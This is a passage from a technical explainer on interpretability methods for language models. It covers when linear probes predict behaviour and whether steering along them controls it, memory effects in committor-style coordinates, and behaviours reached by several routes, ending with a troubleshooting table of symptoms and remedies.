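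Jung and colleagues ran most of these checks. In OLMo-3.1-32B, they steered along a direction that predicted "social" events, which change the relationships between characters. Steering by 16 standard deviations raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24. A random direction of the same length also lowered the share, but the intended direction had a clear effect compared with it. However, they used only one random direction, and 16 standard deviations is far outside the normal range. At 32 standard deviations, seven of 100 stories contained no events and eight had disruptive repetition. Steering also changed how often other types of event occurred.

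Similar probes predicted the next event even better in Gemma-4-31B, but strong pushes in either direction reduced the share of social events and badly damaged the text.

#### Prediction without control, and control without progress

A coordinate can predict a behaviour without controlling it if the network doesn't use the information that the probe reads. In the earlier example with two-entry activations, the probe relies mostly on the less noisy entry. If later layers use only the noisier one, steering along the probe's direction will hardly affect the answer.

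A vector can control a model's answer without measuring progress towards it. For example, adding the output vector for the word "No" at the last layer can make a model write "No" regardless of its earlier reasoning. But in an ordinary response, the activation may not move in that direction until just before the word appears.

#### When features become usable during training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tests when in training a readable feature also becomes usable for steering. The study covered six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight checkpoints of each and four kinds of task. In each case, Xun trained a probe for the correct answer and steered along the probe's direction, using random directions of equal length as the control.

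| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | AUC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 in every model |
| Answer scores in the model's own output | AUC in the largest model rose from 0.524 to 0.909 by step 143,000 |
| Steering no different from random | 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint |
| Steering significantly harmful | 4 combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps |
| Steering significantly helpful | 1 combination, the largest model at step 8,000 |

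These results are good evidence that a probe can be accurate without providing a useful steering direction. Steering didn't work reliably at any stage. The one success had disappeared by the next checkpoint, and about two of the 48 combinations would be expected to cross the significance threshold by chance. The results therefore don't establish the suggestion in the paper's title that features become usable later.

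The probe reached an AUC of 0.99 after less than 1% of training, when the larger models' own outputs were still close to chance, so it may have used some simple property of the prompts. A text-only baseline would help settle this. Xun tried several steering strengths, but only at one layer and along the probe's direction, so other methods might have worked. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

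The study also found that one widely used copy of the Pythia-2.8B checkpoints contained identical weights under different step numbers. Anyone following a coordinate through training can easily catch this problem by comparing the files before starting.

### Memory

If a coordinate is not Markov, its future depends on its earlier values as well as its current one. We can test for this by fitting one model to the outcomes using $s_t$ and another using both $s_t$ and an earlier value, such as $s_{t-10}$, then comparing them on new prompts. For example, among partial responses with $s = 0.5$, 60% of those that rose from 0.2 might end in B, compared with 40% of those that fell from 0.8.

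If a coordinate's past values improve predictions of whether a run will reach A or B first, the coordinate is missing information and can't equal the committor. But past values of even the exact committor may help to predict when the run will reach A or B, because the committor doesn't measure time. If the past helps only with timing, the coordinate is adequate for predicting which behaviour will follow, but not when.

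Memory causes particular trouble when researchers calculate committors from step-to-step transitions instead of full rollouts. *Markov state models revisited* (2026) gives the error for a system divided into a few coarse states:

$$\hat q - q = (I - T)^{-1} d, \qquad d = Tq - q$$

Here $T$ contains the estimated transition probabilities, $q$ the true committors and $\hat q$ the calculated ones. The vector $d$ measures how far the true committors violate the backward equation. The inverse, which covers only the states outside A and B, multiplies each violation by the expected number of visits to that state. If a run on average spends 50 steps in a single intermediate state, a violation of 0.002 per step becomes an error of 0.1.

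A useful test of a summary is to compare the probabilities calculated from it with observed outcomes. *Splitting probabilities as a test of reaction coordinate choice in single-molecule experiments* (2011) applies this test when researchers can observe only one coordinate. In a simulated two-dimensional system, the calculation agreed with the outcomes for a good coordinate, $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$, while $x$ and $y$ were both poor coordinates on their own. The paper notes that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a coordinate to be good.

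Besides using longer lags or full rollouts, researchers can reduce memory by adding earlier values or activations from earlier tokens.

### Several routes to the same behaviour

A model might lose its persona because of a role-play prompt in some conversations and a long emotional exchange in others. Suppose feature $u$ causes the first kind of switch and feature $v$ causes the second, each when it reaches 1. The sum $u + v$ is 1 at $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, but the model has switched only at the first two points. No fixed weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ can represent this rule exactly.

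The committor can still give the probability of reaching B on every route, but it can't identify the route. In *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism*, Minh and Sarupria (2026) simulated salt crystals forming in water at three concentrations. One coordinate, based on the size and order of the crystal, passed the histogram test at all three. Yet in some runs the crystal grew and became ordered at the same time, while in others a large disordered cluster formed first. The second route was more common at higher concentrations. A researcher who wanted to prevent disordered clusters would need a second coordinate.

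Averages can hide the fact that a system has more than one route. Breebaart and colleagues studied a system that could move first along $x$ and then along $y$, or in the reverse order. The average importance of each variable combined the two routes, and the large variation around that average indicated that there was more than one. They also warn that a learned committor is reliable only for routes in its training data.

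To look for routes, researchers can group successful runs by their activations at the same committor value, fit a coordinate to one group, and test it on the others. If the coordinate fails there, they need a label for the route and a separate coordinate for each route.

### Common failures and what to do about them

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Committors vary widely at one coordinate value | Missing variable; probe too simple | Compare high and low cases; add a variable; try a nonlinear probe |
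| Committors are similar but differ from the prediction | Oversampled behaviour; wrong scale | Reweight the data; recalibrate |
| Accuracy falls on new prompts | Leakage between training and test sets; dependence on topic or wording | Split by prompt; train on varied templates |
| A simple baseline does as well | Coordinate tracks position, text or a stated answer | Compare at equal positions; test before the answer appears |
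| Values change with the seed or training sample | Too little data; search over too many candidates | Add prompts; increase the penalty; confirm the selection on new data |
| Good prediction, but steering has no effect | Network doesn't use that information; wrong layer or vector | Try a contrast direction and other layers; otherwise use it only for monitoring |
| Random pushes work as well | Steering damages the model | Use smaller pushes and more random controls |
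| Steering works, but the coordinate moves only at the end | Vector acts directly on the output | Use it only for control; fit a separate coordinate to rollouts |
| Past values improve prediction of the outcome | Memory | Add earlier values or activations; use full rollouts |
| Past values improve prediction of timing only | Committor doesn't measure time | Add a second coordinate for timing |
| Coordinate works for some switches but not others | Several routes | Group the runs; fit one coordinate per route |
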